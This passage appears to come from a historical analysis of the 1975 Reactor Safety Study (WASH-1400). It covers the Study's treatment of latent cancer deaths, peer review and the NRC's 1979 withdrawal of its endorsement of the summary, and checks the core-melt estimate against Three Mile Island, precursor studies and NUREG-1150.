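The Executive Summary opened with its conclusion that the risks were "comparatively small." It predicted that the consequences of reactor accidents would be "no larger, and in many cases much smaller" than those of other accidents, and smaller than earlier studies had led people to believe. The comparison with earlier studies needed a qualification, because the Study's largest number of early deaths, 3,300, is almost the same as the 3,400 that Brookhaven estimated in 1957 for a smaller reactor, and it does not include latent deaths.

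Two charts plotted the chance of accidents against the number of deaths. The line for 100 reactors was far below the lines for air crashes, fires, dam failures, earthquakes and hurricanes, and close to the line for meteorites. According to the text, other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The horizontal axis was labeled "Fatalities," although the line for reactors counted only early deaths, as noted in a footnote to the facing text. In the main report, the team labeled the axis "Early Fatalities" on charts of reactors alone, but "Fatalities" on charts that compared reactors with other hazards.

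A table then listed the average person's yearly chance of dying from various causes. It gave 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents. The last figure comes from the expected number of early deaths at 100 reactors, 0.003 per year, divided among the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a site:

0.003 / 15,000,000 = 2 in 10 billion = 1 in 5 billion.

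The comparison with meteorites had a similar basis. For 100 reactors, the Study put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in a million per year. The summary said this "coincides with" the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American population center. Neither event had ever been observed. The meteorite figure came from a 1968 calculation for the whole world, which the team divided by 16 because the United States has about 6 percent of the earth's land. The chart therefore showed one untested calculation beside another, while most of its other lines were based on historical records.

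The summary reported latent deaths in a form that made them hard to compare with early deaths. It gave them as a yearly rate beside the normal cancer rate, for example 170 deaths a year against 17,000, and never gave the total over the years in which they would occur. It also gave latent deaths only for accidents with a chance of at least 1 in a million, although it reported early deaths for accidents with a chance as low as 1 in a billion. A reader could therefore find the 3,300 early deaths in the largest calculated accident, but not its 1,500 latent deaths a year or their total of about 45,000.

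### Counting the latent deaths

The main report contains the figures for a fuller comparison. For 100 reactors, it gives an expected 0.07 latent deaths per year, and a note explains that this rate would continue for about 30 years after an accident. Each year of operation therefore carries an expected

0.07 × 30 = 2.1 latent deaths,

compared with 0.003 early deaths. Latent deaths outnumber early deaths by about 700 to 1, so the 1-in-5-billion figure leaves out more than 99 percent of the deaths the Study expected.

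The Study's tables are inconsistent about latent deaths. One table in the Executive Summary lists 2 expected deaths a year from reactors, which matches the calculation above, but does not state that nearly all of them are latent. It also assigns them to the 15 million people living near the plants. Two deaths a year among 15 million people is a chance of 1 in 7.5 million, about 670 times the individual risk given a few pages earlier. A table in the main report, which the text describes as including latent effects, gives 0.07 deaths a year for the whole country. It compares the latent deaths from a single year with a full year's deaths from cars and falls.

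Counting latent deaths raises the expected yearly toll from reactors 700-fold but does not change the summary's ranking of risks by average yearly deaths. In the year the summary used, lightning killed 160 Americans, about 75 times the expected toll from reactors with latent deaths included, and motor vehicles killed more than 55,000.

The comparison of large accidents changes more. For 100 reactors, the chance of an accident that causes at least 5,100 latent deaths is about 1 in 10,000 per year, so the chance of at least 1,000 must be higher. The next table adds this result to the summary's figures.

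| Event in the United States | Chance per year of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Explosion | 1 in 120 |
| Fire | 1 in 200 |
| Release of toxic gas | 1 in 1,000 |
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accident at 100 reactors, counting latent deaths | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| Accident at 100 reactors, counting only early deaths | 1 in 1 million |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 1 million |

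With latent deaths included, a reactor accident that kills 1,000 people is at least 100 times more likely than a meteorite that does, though it may still be less likely than any other event in the table. Latent and early deaths may also deserve different weights, because dying of cancer 30 years after an accident usually means losing fewer years of life than dying within weeks. This is a reason to show both numbers and let readers decide how to weigh them.

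### The critics and the Study's defense

The draft's treatment of latent deaths had already drawn criticism. Groups that commented on the draft included the American Physical Society's study group on reactor safety, which Lewis had led, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of reactor safety. The replies appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). Commenters sent about 1,800 pages, and most of the comments that led to changes concerned the calculation of consequences. In response, the team wrote an almost entirely new appendix on the subject.

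The average number of latent cancers rose about sevenfold between the draft and the final version, mainly because the draft had assumed the wrong rate for weather removing radioactive cesium from the environment. The correction also made the area needing decontamination 5 times larger and the area people would have to leave 10 times larger. A separate change in method raised the number of early illnesses by a factor of 6.

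These corrections are direct evidence of how reliable the stated uncertainties were. The draft had given its consequence estimates an error band of a factor of 3 in each direction, but one wrong assumption changed an important result by more than twice that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the changes left the Study's basic finding intact, because reactor risks were still small compared with others. That is a fair reply for average risk, but the charts of deaths could not have shown the sevenfold increase in latent cancers because they left those cancers out.

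The final version drew further criticism. In *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), the Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed the whole Study and disputed the government's use of it as proof that reactors were safe. A year later, Lewis and colleagues found that the Executive Summary did not adequately convey the full consequences of reactor accidents or stress enough how uncertain their probabilities were. They thought these faults had made it easy to misuse, and the Commission later withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

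The complaint about uncertainty is easy to confirm, because the summary gives its error factors only in small notes under the charts. Its main text states the 1-in-20,000 chance of a core melt, the 3,300 deaths and the 1-in-5-billion individual risk without ranges.

The Study did disclose latent deaths, despite the complaint about them. The reviewers credited it with being the first to calculate delayed cancers, thyroid damage, genetic defects and land contamination systematically, even if it had not displayed them prominently. Much of the case against the Executive Summary therefore rests on numbers that the Study itself had published.

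According to their footnote, the charts left out latent deaths because nobody had data on any delayed harm from other disasters, and counting only early deaths kept the comparison consistent. This would be convincing if the omitted deaths were similar in proportion for all the disasters, but for reactors they were about 700 times the deaths shown. The main report's example of delayed harm from other accidents was the X-rays given to injured people, which could hardly cause a comparable number of deaths.

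The Study also argued that the extra cancers would be difficult to detect. The largest accident would cause 1,500 extra cancer deaths a year among about 10 million people, who would normally suffer 17,000. This increase of about 9 percent would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation. The statistical point is reasonable, and it means that doctors could rarely link a particular death to the accident, but it does not change how many people would die. The same accident would roughly double the number of thyroid nodules, which are small and usually treatable lumps, and the Study agreed that this increase would be noticeable.

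The summary stated that the team had not judged whether the risks were acceptable and left that decision to society. This disclaimer appears at the end of the introduction, after the charts and the conclusion that the risks were comparatively small. Lewis and colleagues found that people had nevertheless used the Study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and they wanted this use discouraged.

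### How far the health estimates could be wrong

The reviewers judged the Study's biology less harshly than its summary. After consulting specialists in radiation and health, they found the Study's estimate of early deaths as reasonable as any other. Its central assumption was that half the people exposed to 510 rads would die even with careful hospital treatment. Specialists' estimates of this dose ranged from about 400 to 600 rads. The lower figure would double the calculated number of early deaths and the higher one would halve it, both within the factor of 4 that the Study allowed in each direction.

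The Reactor Safety Study assumed that the whole country's medical resources would be available after a serious accident. Lewis and colleagues thought this likely, but pointed out that nobody had demonstrated the ability to treat so many people or even planned for it well. With only minimal care, a dose of 340 rads would kill half of those exposed, and there would be about three times as many early deaths.

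Specialists disagreed about cancer by more than the Study's stated range. One dispute was over how radiation adds to the cancers people would get anyway. The Study used an absolute-risk model, in which a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers whatever the normal rate. In a relative-risk model, the dose multiplies the normal rate, which climbs steeply with age. Applying the relative-risk model to all cancers would multiply the Study's estimate by 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and by 4 if it lasted for life. The best human evidence came from atomic bomb survivors and uranium miners, but it could not yet settle the question because most of them were still alive. Leukemia seemed to fit the absolute-risk model, while many other cancers showed no sign of declining after 30 years.

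The other dispute was over whether, and by how much, to reduce the estimated harm from small doses received slowly. The health advisers had recommended counting some of these doses at a fifth of their full effect. Most specialists the reviewers consulted accepted some reduction but disagreed about its size. Others thought there should be none, and a very few thought low doses might be more harmful per rem than high ones. The reduction had roughly halved the Study's estimate of cancers. Removing it and also using the lifetime relative-risk model would raise that estimate about eightfold.

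The Study allowed for latent deaths up to 3 times its central estimate. Lewis and colleagues judged that an upper limit of about 5 times that estimate, and certainly no more than 10 times, would cover most of the scholarly disagreement. They attributed the Study's narrow range to its choice of experts, whose views did not cover the full range in the field, and did not question the experts' honesty or effort.

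The Study's factor of 3 gives up to 135,000 latent deaths in the largest case. The reviewers' limits give 225,000 or, at the extreme, 450,000. Under those limits, the expected toll from 100 reactors would rise from about 2 deaths a year to between 10 and 21, still well below the number killed by lightning. This range allows for the dispute about cancer but not for any error in the probability of a core melt.

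## Peer review and the uses the regulator allowed

Outside experts had a chance to find many of the Study's faults before it was final. The team asked environmental groups, critics of nuclear power, lawyers, government agencies, reactor manufacturers and electric utilities to comment on the draft. It received about 90 replies, some from people it had not asked. Lewis and colleagues later judged this review inadequate, and the NRC agreed.

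### How the team handled the comments

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appendix on the comments describes how the team sorted them into three groups. The smallest group led to changes in the report. A somewhat larger group raised significant points that the team answered without changing it. The team decided that the large majority needed no response because they were editorial, went beyond the Study's scope, were based on a misreading of the draft, or expressed disagreement without facts or analysis.

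Unlike the consequence estimates, the core-melt estimate barely changed, going from 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year to 5 in 100,000. The team added large electrical fires like the one at Browns Ferry, tripled the probability of certain accidents in which a boiling water reactor fails to shut down, and corrected some minor errors. The small change after 1,800 pages of comment is evidence of a robust estimate only to the extent that the commenters had been able to check it thoroughly.

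Few outside organizations had the resources to check so large a study thoroughly. A very large share of the qualified people worked for the reactor industry, where, the Review Group remarked, there were "surely some inhibitions." The final version appeared 14 months after the draft, but critics had less time than that because the team needed part of it for revision. Many finished their reviews only after the Study was complete, and some sent their first comments to the Review Group.

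The AEC's regulatory staff had the expertise to review the Study but belonged to the agency that sponsored it. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the staff's director, Muntzing, considered the draft optimistic in some parts of the consequence calculation, but he reported "substantial agreement" with its conclusion that the risk was very low and smaller than most other risks people face.

Lewis and colleagues also found that the team had evaded or ignored some good comments. In the case they called egregious, commenters had often suggested labeling the deaths in the Executive Summary's charts "early fatalities," and the team neither made the change nor responded. In another case, the team defended fault trees with a chart of 50 failure rates that the method had predicted to within a factor of 4, but did not mention that the rates were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose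 failure rate depends on a single part with a known record.

A third case involved a calculation that the reviewers could repeat. Commenters had worried that contaminated groundwater would reach rivers. The team replied that, even in a fairly small river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second, the concentration of radioactive strontium would peak well below the limit for drinking water. The reviewers took the release rate from the Study's own appendix, more than 100 curies a day (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). Such a river carries about 32 billion liters a day, so the concentration is at least

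100 / 32 billion = 3.1 billionths of a curie per liter.

The limit was 0.3 billionths, so the contamination would have exceeded it by a factor of 10.

One commenter, whose company had reviewed the Study, told the Review Group that the company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and concluded that 34 of them remained in the final version. The commenter's breakdown is hard to reconcile with that total. By this account, the Study team had answered 14 points adequately in its appendix and nine inadequately, and had made eight other revisions, of which four were adequate, three were improvements and one was inadequate. Subtracting the 14 adequate answers and four adequate revisions from 45 leaves 27 deficiencies, or 24 if the three improvements also count as repairs, which is still more than half. The Review Group quoted the tally without endorsing the individual complaints.

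### Why outsiders could not follow the calculations

Lewis and colleagues called the Study's lack of "scrutability" a major failing. A calculation is scrutable if a qualified outsider can trace it from the data to the result and repeat it without undue hardship. The Study was nearly a foot thick, with a main report of about 150 pages, a separate summary and eleven appendices. It had no index, and its pages were not numbered consecutively. Readers following a subject went from the main report to one appendix and then another, often without reaching the final explanation. About thirty pages on failures with a shared cause appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix. Another appendix referred readers to both passages, with no note that they were identical.

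The team's account of the comments supports this criticism. One reason it gave for not responding to a comment was that the requested information was already in the draft and the commenter had apparently missed it because the report was so long. The team treated this as a reader's oversight, but these comments were evidence that the review was not working, because commenters could not check assumptions they could not find.

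The reviewers were concerned that outsiders had no good grounds for trusting an obscure calculation, though they did not claim that it must be wrong. They considered peer review the only known method of quality control for technical work, but acknowledged that it can show only that the work meets the normal standards of the field. The core-melt estimate especially needed review because experience could not test a figure as low as 1 in 20,000. The reviewers recommended that future studies allow enough time for review and give responsible reviewers access to the supporting documents.

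### Poor comments and a defensive staff

Lewis and colleagues blamed the commenters as well as the team. In debates about reactor safety, they wrote, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything." Serious technical criticism was buried among comments that contained no analysis or evidence of error. Many people had written about whether nuclear power was acceptable, which drew effort away from checking the numbers. The Study had encouraged this by presenting its conclusions in a way that suggested the risks were acceptable. The reviewers wanted future projects to separate technical review from social commentary from the start.

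The Lewis Committee described part of the NRC staff as defensive at best and, at worst, as having a "siege mentality." It acknowledged that it might be asking too much to expect people under both rational and irrational attack to tell the two apart. Its main example of this defensiveness was the staff's long defense of the calculation for control rod failures, which took the square root of the product of an upper and a lower bound. The bounds differed by a factor of a million, so the result was 1,000 times higher than the lower bound, which the committee considered irrelevant, and 1,000 times lower than the upper bound.

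The distrust also led to an accusation of dishonesty. E. Gilbert, a member of the Study team, had written memos describing two ways to treat quality assurance, the inspections meant to ensure that builders and operators follow a plant's design. The team could gather only evidence that the inspections worked, or it could start from the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert recommended the second. The final Study left out a long section on quality assurance, which the team said was not relevant. Daniel Ford, the executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Review Group that the team had deliberately avoided unfavorable information.

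The Review Group found the charge without merit, although von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of its report. The group also strongly disapproved of the team for even considering gathering only favorable evidence. Gilbert believed that the inspection findings should give the public confidence, but he supported omitting them because opponents of nuclear power could misuse them. His explanation shows that at least one member of the team considered how critics might use a finding when judging whether to publish it, though it does not establish dishonesty.

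### From praise to withdrawal

The NRC published the Study in October 1975 and, in its press release, called it a "realistic assessment" of reactor risks. The agency's chairman described the Study as "soundly based and impressive" and said the Commission believed it gave an objective and meaningful estimate of the risk to the public. In the release, the NRC also repeated the 1-in-5-billion chance of death for people living near a plant and said the team had carefully considered all 1,800 pages of comments.

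After the Review Group reported in September 1978, the Commission had to decide how much of this to take back. In the NRC's (1978) transcript of a public briefing that December, a staff member named Bunch admitted that his colleagues could not agree on what the Review Group had said. He thought some people had read their own views into its report. Commissioner John Ahearne understood Harold Lewis to have said that the uncertainties were too large for the numbers to be used either absolutely or relatively, but the staff's draft policy still allowed some use of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the Commission to call the Study discredited, which most of the staff opposed.

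The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the resulting policy statement to Congress on January 18. The Commission accepted the Review Group's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary." It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said it did not regard the Study's numerical estimate of the overall risk as reliable, which was blunter than the Review Group's advice not to use the absolute values uncritically. The Commission still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions and told its staff to use parts of the Study where the data and methods were good enough.

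These positions are compatible because the overall estimate depended on every part of the calculation, including the weakest, while the answer to a narrower question might depend only on parts with good data. Instructions issued to the staff with the statement made this distinction a working rule.

| Use | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Comparing the Study's overall risk results with other hazards | Show the wide uncertainty, and note how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates far below the limits set by experience |
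| Ranking accident sequences or plant features | The systems must be similar enough that a lack of data does not invalidate the comparison |
| Estimating the absolute probability that a subsystem will fail | The data must be adequate, and the analyst must either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis |
| Using the Study's accident probabilities in a regulatory decision | Never as the principal basis; comparisons of designs or requirements must take explicit account of the Review Group's criticisms |
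| Using the consequence model for a particular site | Not as the basis for licensing until analysts refine and test it; relative comparisons may serve as secondary evidence |

The condition on comparisons with other hazards closely follows von Hippel's reservation about estimates that experience cannot confirm. Under the rule for subsystems, analysts could probably use the Study's estimate for emergency diesel generators if they also gave its uncertainty, but not its estimate for the rupture of a large pipe, which depended heavily on judgment. The Commission also ordered the staff to send the Review Group's report and the policy statement to all known recipients of the Study, and to enclose both with any copy it sent out later.

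### How the staff had used the numbers

In December 1978 the NRC staff had surveyed its reliance on the Study. Stephen Lewis (1979), a staff lawyer and not the Review Group's chairman, sent the survey to a licensing appeal board the following March. The survey lists only two cases in which the staff had relied on the Study's absolute risk values for a specific licensing purpose, and nine in which it had used them for relative comparisons. More often, the staff had used the Study to support a conclusion it had reached on other grounds, or had used the Study's method without its numbers.

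Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation, concluded that only three uses of the Study needed reconsideration. The first was a numerical safety goal for accidents in which a scram fails, which the staff had set using the Study's core-melt probability as a benchmark. The second concerned the licensing requirements for a proposed breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. The third was an assurance about the reliability of direct-current power supplies, which the NRC's safety advisers had questioned.

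The survey gives limited reassurance because the staff was judging its own conduct. Denton acknowledged that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly qualified the uncertainties. He also reported that some argued that reliance on the Study had contributed to faulty decisions and misled Congress about certain safety issues. He thought the record showed that the Study had been used cautiously overall, but conceded that the record could not show how much the Study had influenced the staff's views.

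### When a ranking is more reliable than an estimate

Two estimates can both be badly wrong and still be in the right order. If an analyst underestimates the probability of every accident sequence by a factor of ten, the total will be ten times too low, but the most likely sequence will still rank first. The ratio between any two sequences' probabilities will also be correct, because the error cancels.

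The cancellation depends on how much of the error the estimates share. For two log-normal estimates A and B, the uncertainty of their ratio is given by

σ²(A/B) = σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2ρσ(A)σ(B),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, as before, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. A correlation of 1 means that the errors always move together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The next table applies the formula to two sequences, each with an error factor of 10.

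| Correlation between the errors | Error factor of the ratio | Chance the order is right if one median is twice the other | Chance the order is right if one median is ten times the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 26 | 64% | 88% |

If the errors in two estimates are unrelated, their ratio is less certain than either estimate. Even so, when the medians differ tenfold, they rank the two correctly 88 percent of the time. When they differ twofold, the ranking is only slightly more reliable than chance. The NRC required the systems being compared to be similar because sequences that involve the same kinds of equipment and the same data are more likely to share their errors.

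An error that affects only some accident sequences can reverse their ranking. Suppose one accident requires two backup pumps to fail, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and another requires a single part to fail, with a chance of 1 in 100,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million, and the single-part accident is ten times more likely. But if a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000, which makes the pump accident ten times more likely than the single-part accident. The Review Group had found the Study's treatment of such shared causes inadequate, so this weakness affects its rankings as well as its total.

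A ranking also cannot include an accident that nobody has thought of, and it may not hold at a plant with different equipment. Some comparisons that look relative still depend on an absolute number. To support its assurance about direct-current power, the staff had calculated that losing both supplies at once would melt the core less than once in 2 million reactor-years. It compared this with the Study's total of 1 in 20,000 and called the contribution negligible, since it was at most 1 percent. If the true total were ten times lower than the Study's estimate, the same accident could account for up to 10 percent. The two figures came from separate calculations, so there was little reason to expect their errors to cancel.

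Where the conditions hold, a ranking can be useful without a reliable total. Lewis and colleagues cited a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. The Study had identified it as the largest contributor to the core-melt probability of the pressurized water reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The reviewers complained that the NRC had been slower to act on other rankings. Its research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the Study's finding that transients, small losses of coolant and human errors contributed much of the risk.

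### Whether the NRC had repudiated the Study

Press reports differed on what the Commission had withdrawn. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) applied the judgment to the whole Study. The headline of *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), in the engineering periodical *Technology and Society*, was more precise because it referred only to the summary. On January 23, the host of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report opened *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion, by telling viewers that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report, without distinguishing the report from its summary.

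The guests disagreed too. John Taylor, who ran Westinghouse's water reactor division, said the Commission had not "pulled away endorsement" and would use the techniques more effectively. He argued that safety rested on engineering standards and backup systems that predated the Study. Henry Kendall, a physicist and co-founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the statement a repudiation of the Study's central findings. He thought it had demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe, and he wanted the NRC to review every operating plant.

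Taylor correctly said that the Commission supported the method in its statement, but he did not mention that it had also withdrawn the summary and rejected the overall estimate. Kendall was right that the government could no longer cite that estimate as proof of safety, and he acknowledged that this did not prove reactors unsafe. Harold Lewis, also on the program, said the review had made people less clear about the safety of nuclear power, and he did not think it justified re-examining every plant.

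It is fair to say that the NRC repudiated the Executive Summary. It is also defensible to say that it repudiated the overall risk estimate, if that means the Commission stopped vouching for the number and not that anyone had shown it to be false. But the Commission did not repudiate the Study as a whole, because it kept the method and allowed its staff to use many of the component results.

The policy's practical effect was nevertheless broader than its wording. In its online history, the NRC quotes Tom Murley, by then a veteran of the agency, as saying the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff." Although the Commission had called for wider use of risk assessment, the method fell out of favor until the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

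## Checking the estimate against later accidents and studies

In 1978 the only direct check on the core-melt estimate was the record of about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which ruled out only rates above about 1 in 100. If the chance of a melt is p per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is

(1 − p)^n,

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. That value is the 95 percent upper limit on the rate.

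Confirming the Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 by experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. Lewis and colleagues put the Navy's experience at about 2,000 reactor-years. Counting it would have lowered the upper limit to about 1 in 770, but they questioned whether it applied to commercial plants. A 1981 industry comparison that defended the Study's error bounds did include Navy reactors.

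### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to reduce pressure but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought from their instrument readings that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material reached the public.

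The Three Mile Island accident began as a transient and became a small loss of coolant, which human error then made much worse. The Study had ranked all three among the main contributors to risk, and six months before the accident the Review Group had complained that the NRC was neglecting them.

A panel that included Rasmussen later described the accident as, in effect, confirming a prediction by the Study. The panel's report, which the NRC's executive director sent to the Commission (Taylor, 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*), cited the presidential inquiry's finding that the accident was of the most probable type in the Study's analysis of a similar reactor.

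In *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, the NRC's director of research, Minogue (1983), gave the method less credit. He thought a risk assessment could readily predict which functions and systems would fail in such an accident. But the method was poor at modeling errors of commission, in which people do something harmful rather than omit a step. That is a large gap in this case, because the core would probably have survived if the operators had not interfered with the emergency cooling.

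The accident also tested the calculated probability of a core melt. By March 1979, American power reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years, including smaller and older plants that the figure of 300 leaves out. The table shows the probability of at least one core melt by then.

| Assumed core-melt rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one melt in 450 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the Study's lower bound) | 0.4% |
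| 1 in 20,000 (the Study's median) | 2% |
| 1 in 4,000 (the Study's upper bound) | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 450 | 63% |

The accident made higher melt rates more credible, but it did not refute the Study, because events with a 2 percent chance do happen. One melt in 450 reactor-years gives a 90 percent confidence interval for the melt rate of about 1 in 8,800 to 1 in 95 per reactor-year. That interval excludes the Study's median but includes its upper bound.

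How far one accident should move an estimate depends on how certain the estimate was. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change by weighting each possible rate by how probable the record would be at that rate. An analyst who fully accepted the Study's median of 1 in 20,000 and its error factor of 5 should raise the median to about 1 in 8,000 after one melt in 450 reactor-years. With the same starting median and an error factor of 30, the median should rise to about 1 in 1,700. The Review Group's complaint about narrow error bounds therefore mattered in practice, because an analyst who starts with bounds that are too narrow will revise the estimate too little after an accident.

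But a single accident cannot establish that the rate was 1 in 450. If the true rate had been 1 in 2,000, the country would still have had about a one-in-five chance of a melt by 1979. The accident also cannot establish the rate for plants that changed their equipment and training in response.

### Estimating the rate from near misses

Near misses are much more common than core melts. The Review Group had recommended analyzing them with the Study's methods, and the NRC began such a program in June 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 as precursors, events that could form an important part of a sequence leading to severe core damage.

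For each precursor, they used event trees to estimate how likely core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong. If a transient had occurred, they calculated the chance that the remaining safety systems would also fail. If a safety system had been out of order with no transient, they calculated how many transients to expect during that time. Suppose a plant's backup feedwater system was unavailable for two weeks, the plant lost its main feedwater three times a year on average, and the last remaining means of cooling failed once in 100 attempts. The probability of core damage was then about

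3 × 2/52 × 1/100 = 0.0012.

That would place the event just above 1 in 1,000, the threshold at which Minarick and Kukielka counted a precursor as significant. Fifty-two events met that threshold, and about 38 percent of them involved human error. Three Mile Island ranked first, followed by the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb short-circuited the power supply to important instruments.

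In outline, adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives a core-damage rate:

rate = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ) / reactor-years.

Twenty events that each had a 1 in 20 chance of damaging a core would count as much as one accident. The resulting estimate for severe core damage was between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times the Study's estimate for a full melt. Severe damage can stop short of a full melt, but that difference cannot account for most of the gap.

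The component estimates agreed much better than the totals. Minarick and Kukielka derived failure probabilities and transient frequencies from plant records, and many were within a factor of 10 of the Study's medians. Minogue attributed the significant differences in predictions partly to common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason, and to subtle interactions between systems, which risk assessments could not yet model.

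The precursor estimate was very uncertain. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of it, and some of the other inputs came from a handful of events. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100. If it was too high by a factor of 100, the corrected figure would agree with the Study's.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, reassessed the main events and concluded that the estimated rate was 30 times too high. The corrected rate would be between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700. According to Minogue's account, however, the institute counted operating time into 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which lowers any rate. It also allowed for the expected benefit of repairs made after the accidents, which is reasonable in a forecast but cannot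 show that the rate in the 1970s had been low.

Some of the institute's other objections were stronger. It argued that the event trees were too general to represent actual equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising, as the Review Group had argued about the Study. After considering the reviews, the original analysts lowered their estimate by less than a quarter, to between 1 in 770 and 1 in 290.

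*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the industry's and the NRC's estimates of the probability of core damage event by event. For the ten most serious precursors, the industry's probabilities averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's. That average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the probability at 100 percent because core damage had happened. For the other nine, the average was only 2 percent, a disagreement of about 50 to 1 over events that both sides could study in detail.

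By 1983 the published risk assessments of individual plants gave an average core-damage rate of about 1 in 3,300 per reactor-year, six times the Study's figure. Minogue considered this rate consistent with the precursor results once Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out, and he assumed that later repairs had prevented similar accidents. Excluding an accident after fixing its cause can be fair, but an analyst who does so every time will always end up with a reassuring record. Counting every old accident forever overstates the risk, because it ignores later improvements.

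A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 1 in 4,000, equal to the Study's upper bound. The follow-up precursor study for those years also found signs of a lower average rate, although some of the decreases in its inputs were not statistically significant.

### NUREG-1150 and the two original plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, was a new risk assessment of five plants. The Study had also covered two of them, Surry and Peach Bottom, so the results could be compared directly. Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Review Group, chaired the panel that reviewed the second draft and made the comparison. It covers only accidents that begin inside the plant's own systems, because the Study had not explicitly treated fires, earthquakes and other outside events in the same way.

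| Result | Surry, 1975 | Surry, NUREG-1150 | Peach Bottom, 1975 | Peach Bottom, NUREG-1150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median core-damage rate per reactor-year | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 530,000 |
| 95th percentile divided by median | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Share of core-damage accidents in which the containment stays intact | None | 82% | None | 26% |

The Surry estimates differ by a factor of 2.6, well within the Study's stated uncertainty. The Peach Bottom estimates differ by a factor of 15, and the new median falls below the Study's lower bound for that plant. But both plants had changed, so the new estimates could have differed even if the old ones had been right.

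At Peach Bottom, 96 percent of the Study's original estimate came from failed scrams and the loss of long-term cooling. The owner later modified the plant to deal with failed scrams and vent the containment if long-term cooling failed. Better calculations also showed that the core would produce less power after a failed scram. Removing that 96 percent leaves about 1 in 860,000, fairly close to the new median. Most of what remained came from station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid and emergency alternating-current power.

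The closer agreement at Surry is partly the result of large changes that offset each other. New connections between the plant's two units gave each one more backup cooling, but analysts had also learned that the seals on the main coolant pumps could fail, which raised the estimated chance of a small loss of coolant tenfold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists this among the failures that were less well recognized at the time of the Study. Accidents involving a loss of coolant or a bypassed containment fell from 72 percent of Surry's core-damage rate to 23 percent, while transients and blackouts rose from 28 to 77 percent. This shift is also relevant to the view that rankings are more reliable than totals, because Surry's total changed less than the order of its main causes.

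The similar error ranges do not show that the Study's bounds were wide enough, because two assessments can give similar bounds when they leave out similar things. Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, acknowledged that the new assessment excluded operators' errors of commission, accidents during low-power operation or shutdown, and sabotage. He added that recent studies and events suggested shutdown accidents might contribute significantly to core damage. The NRC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that only people who thoroughly understood the assessment's limitations should use its results. A committee of the American Nuclear Society nevertheless noted that all five plants met the NRC's safety goals.

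Estimates of harm to the public were much less certain than those of core damage. Some distributions for public harm were so skewed that the mean was higher than the 95th percentile, which happens in a log-normal distribution only when the error factor exceeds about 220. In such cases, most of the mean comes from very high values of risk that the analysts considered less than 5 percent likely.

Three Mile Island prompted part of this work because it released far less radioactive material than the Study's models would have predicted. Later research on how containments behave suggested that the Study's assumption that every core melt would eventually breach the containment was too pessimistic, especially for Surry.

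### Core melts in the United States and abroad

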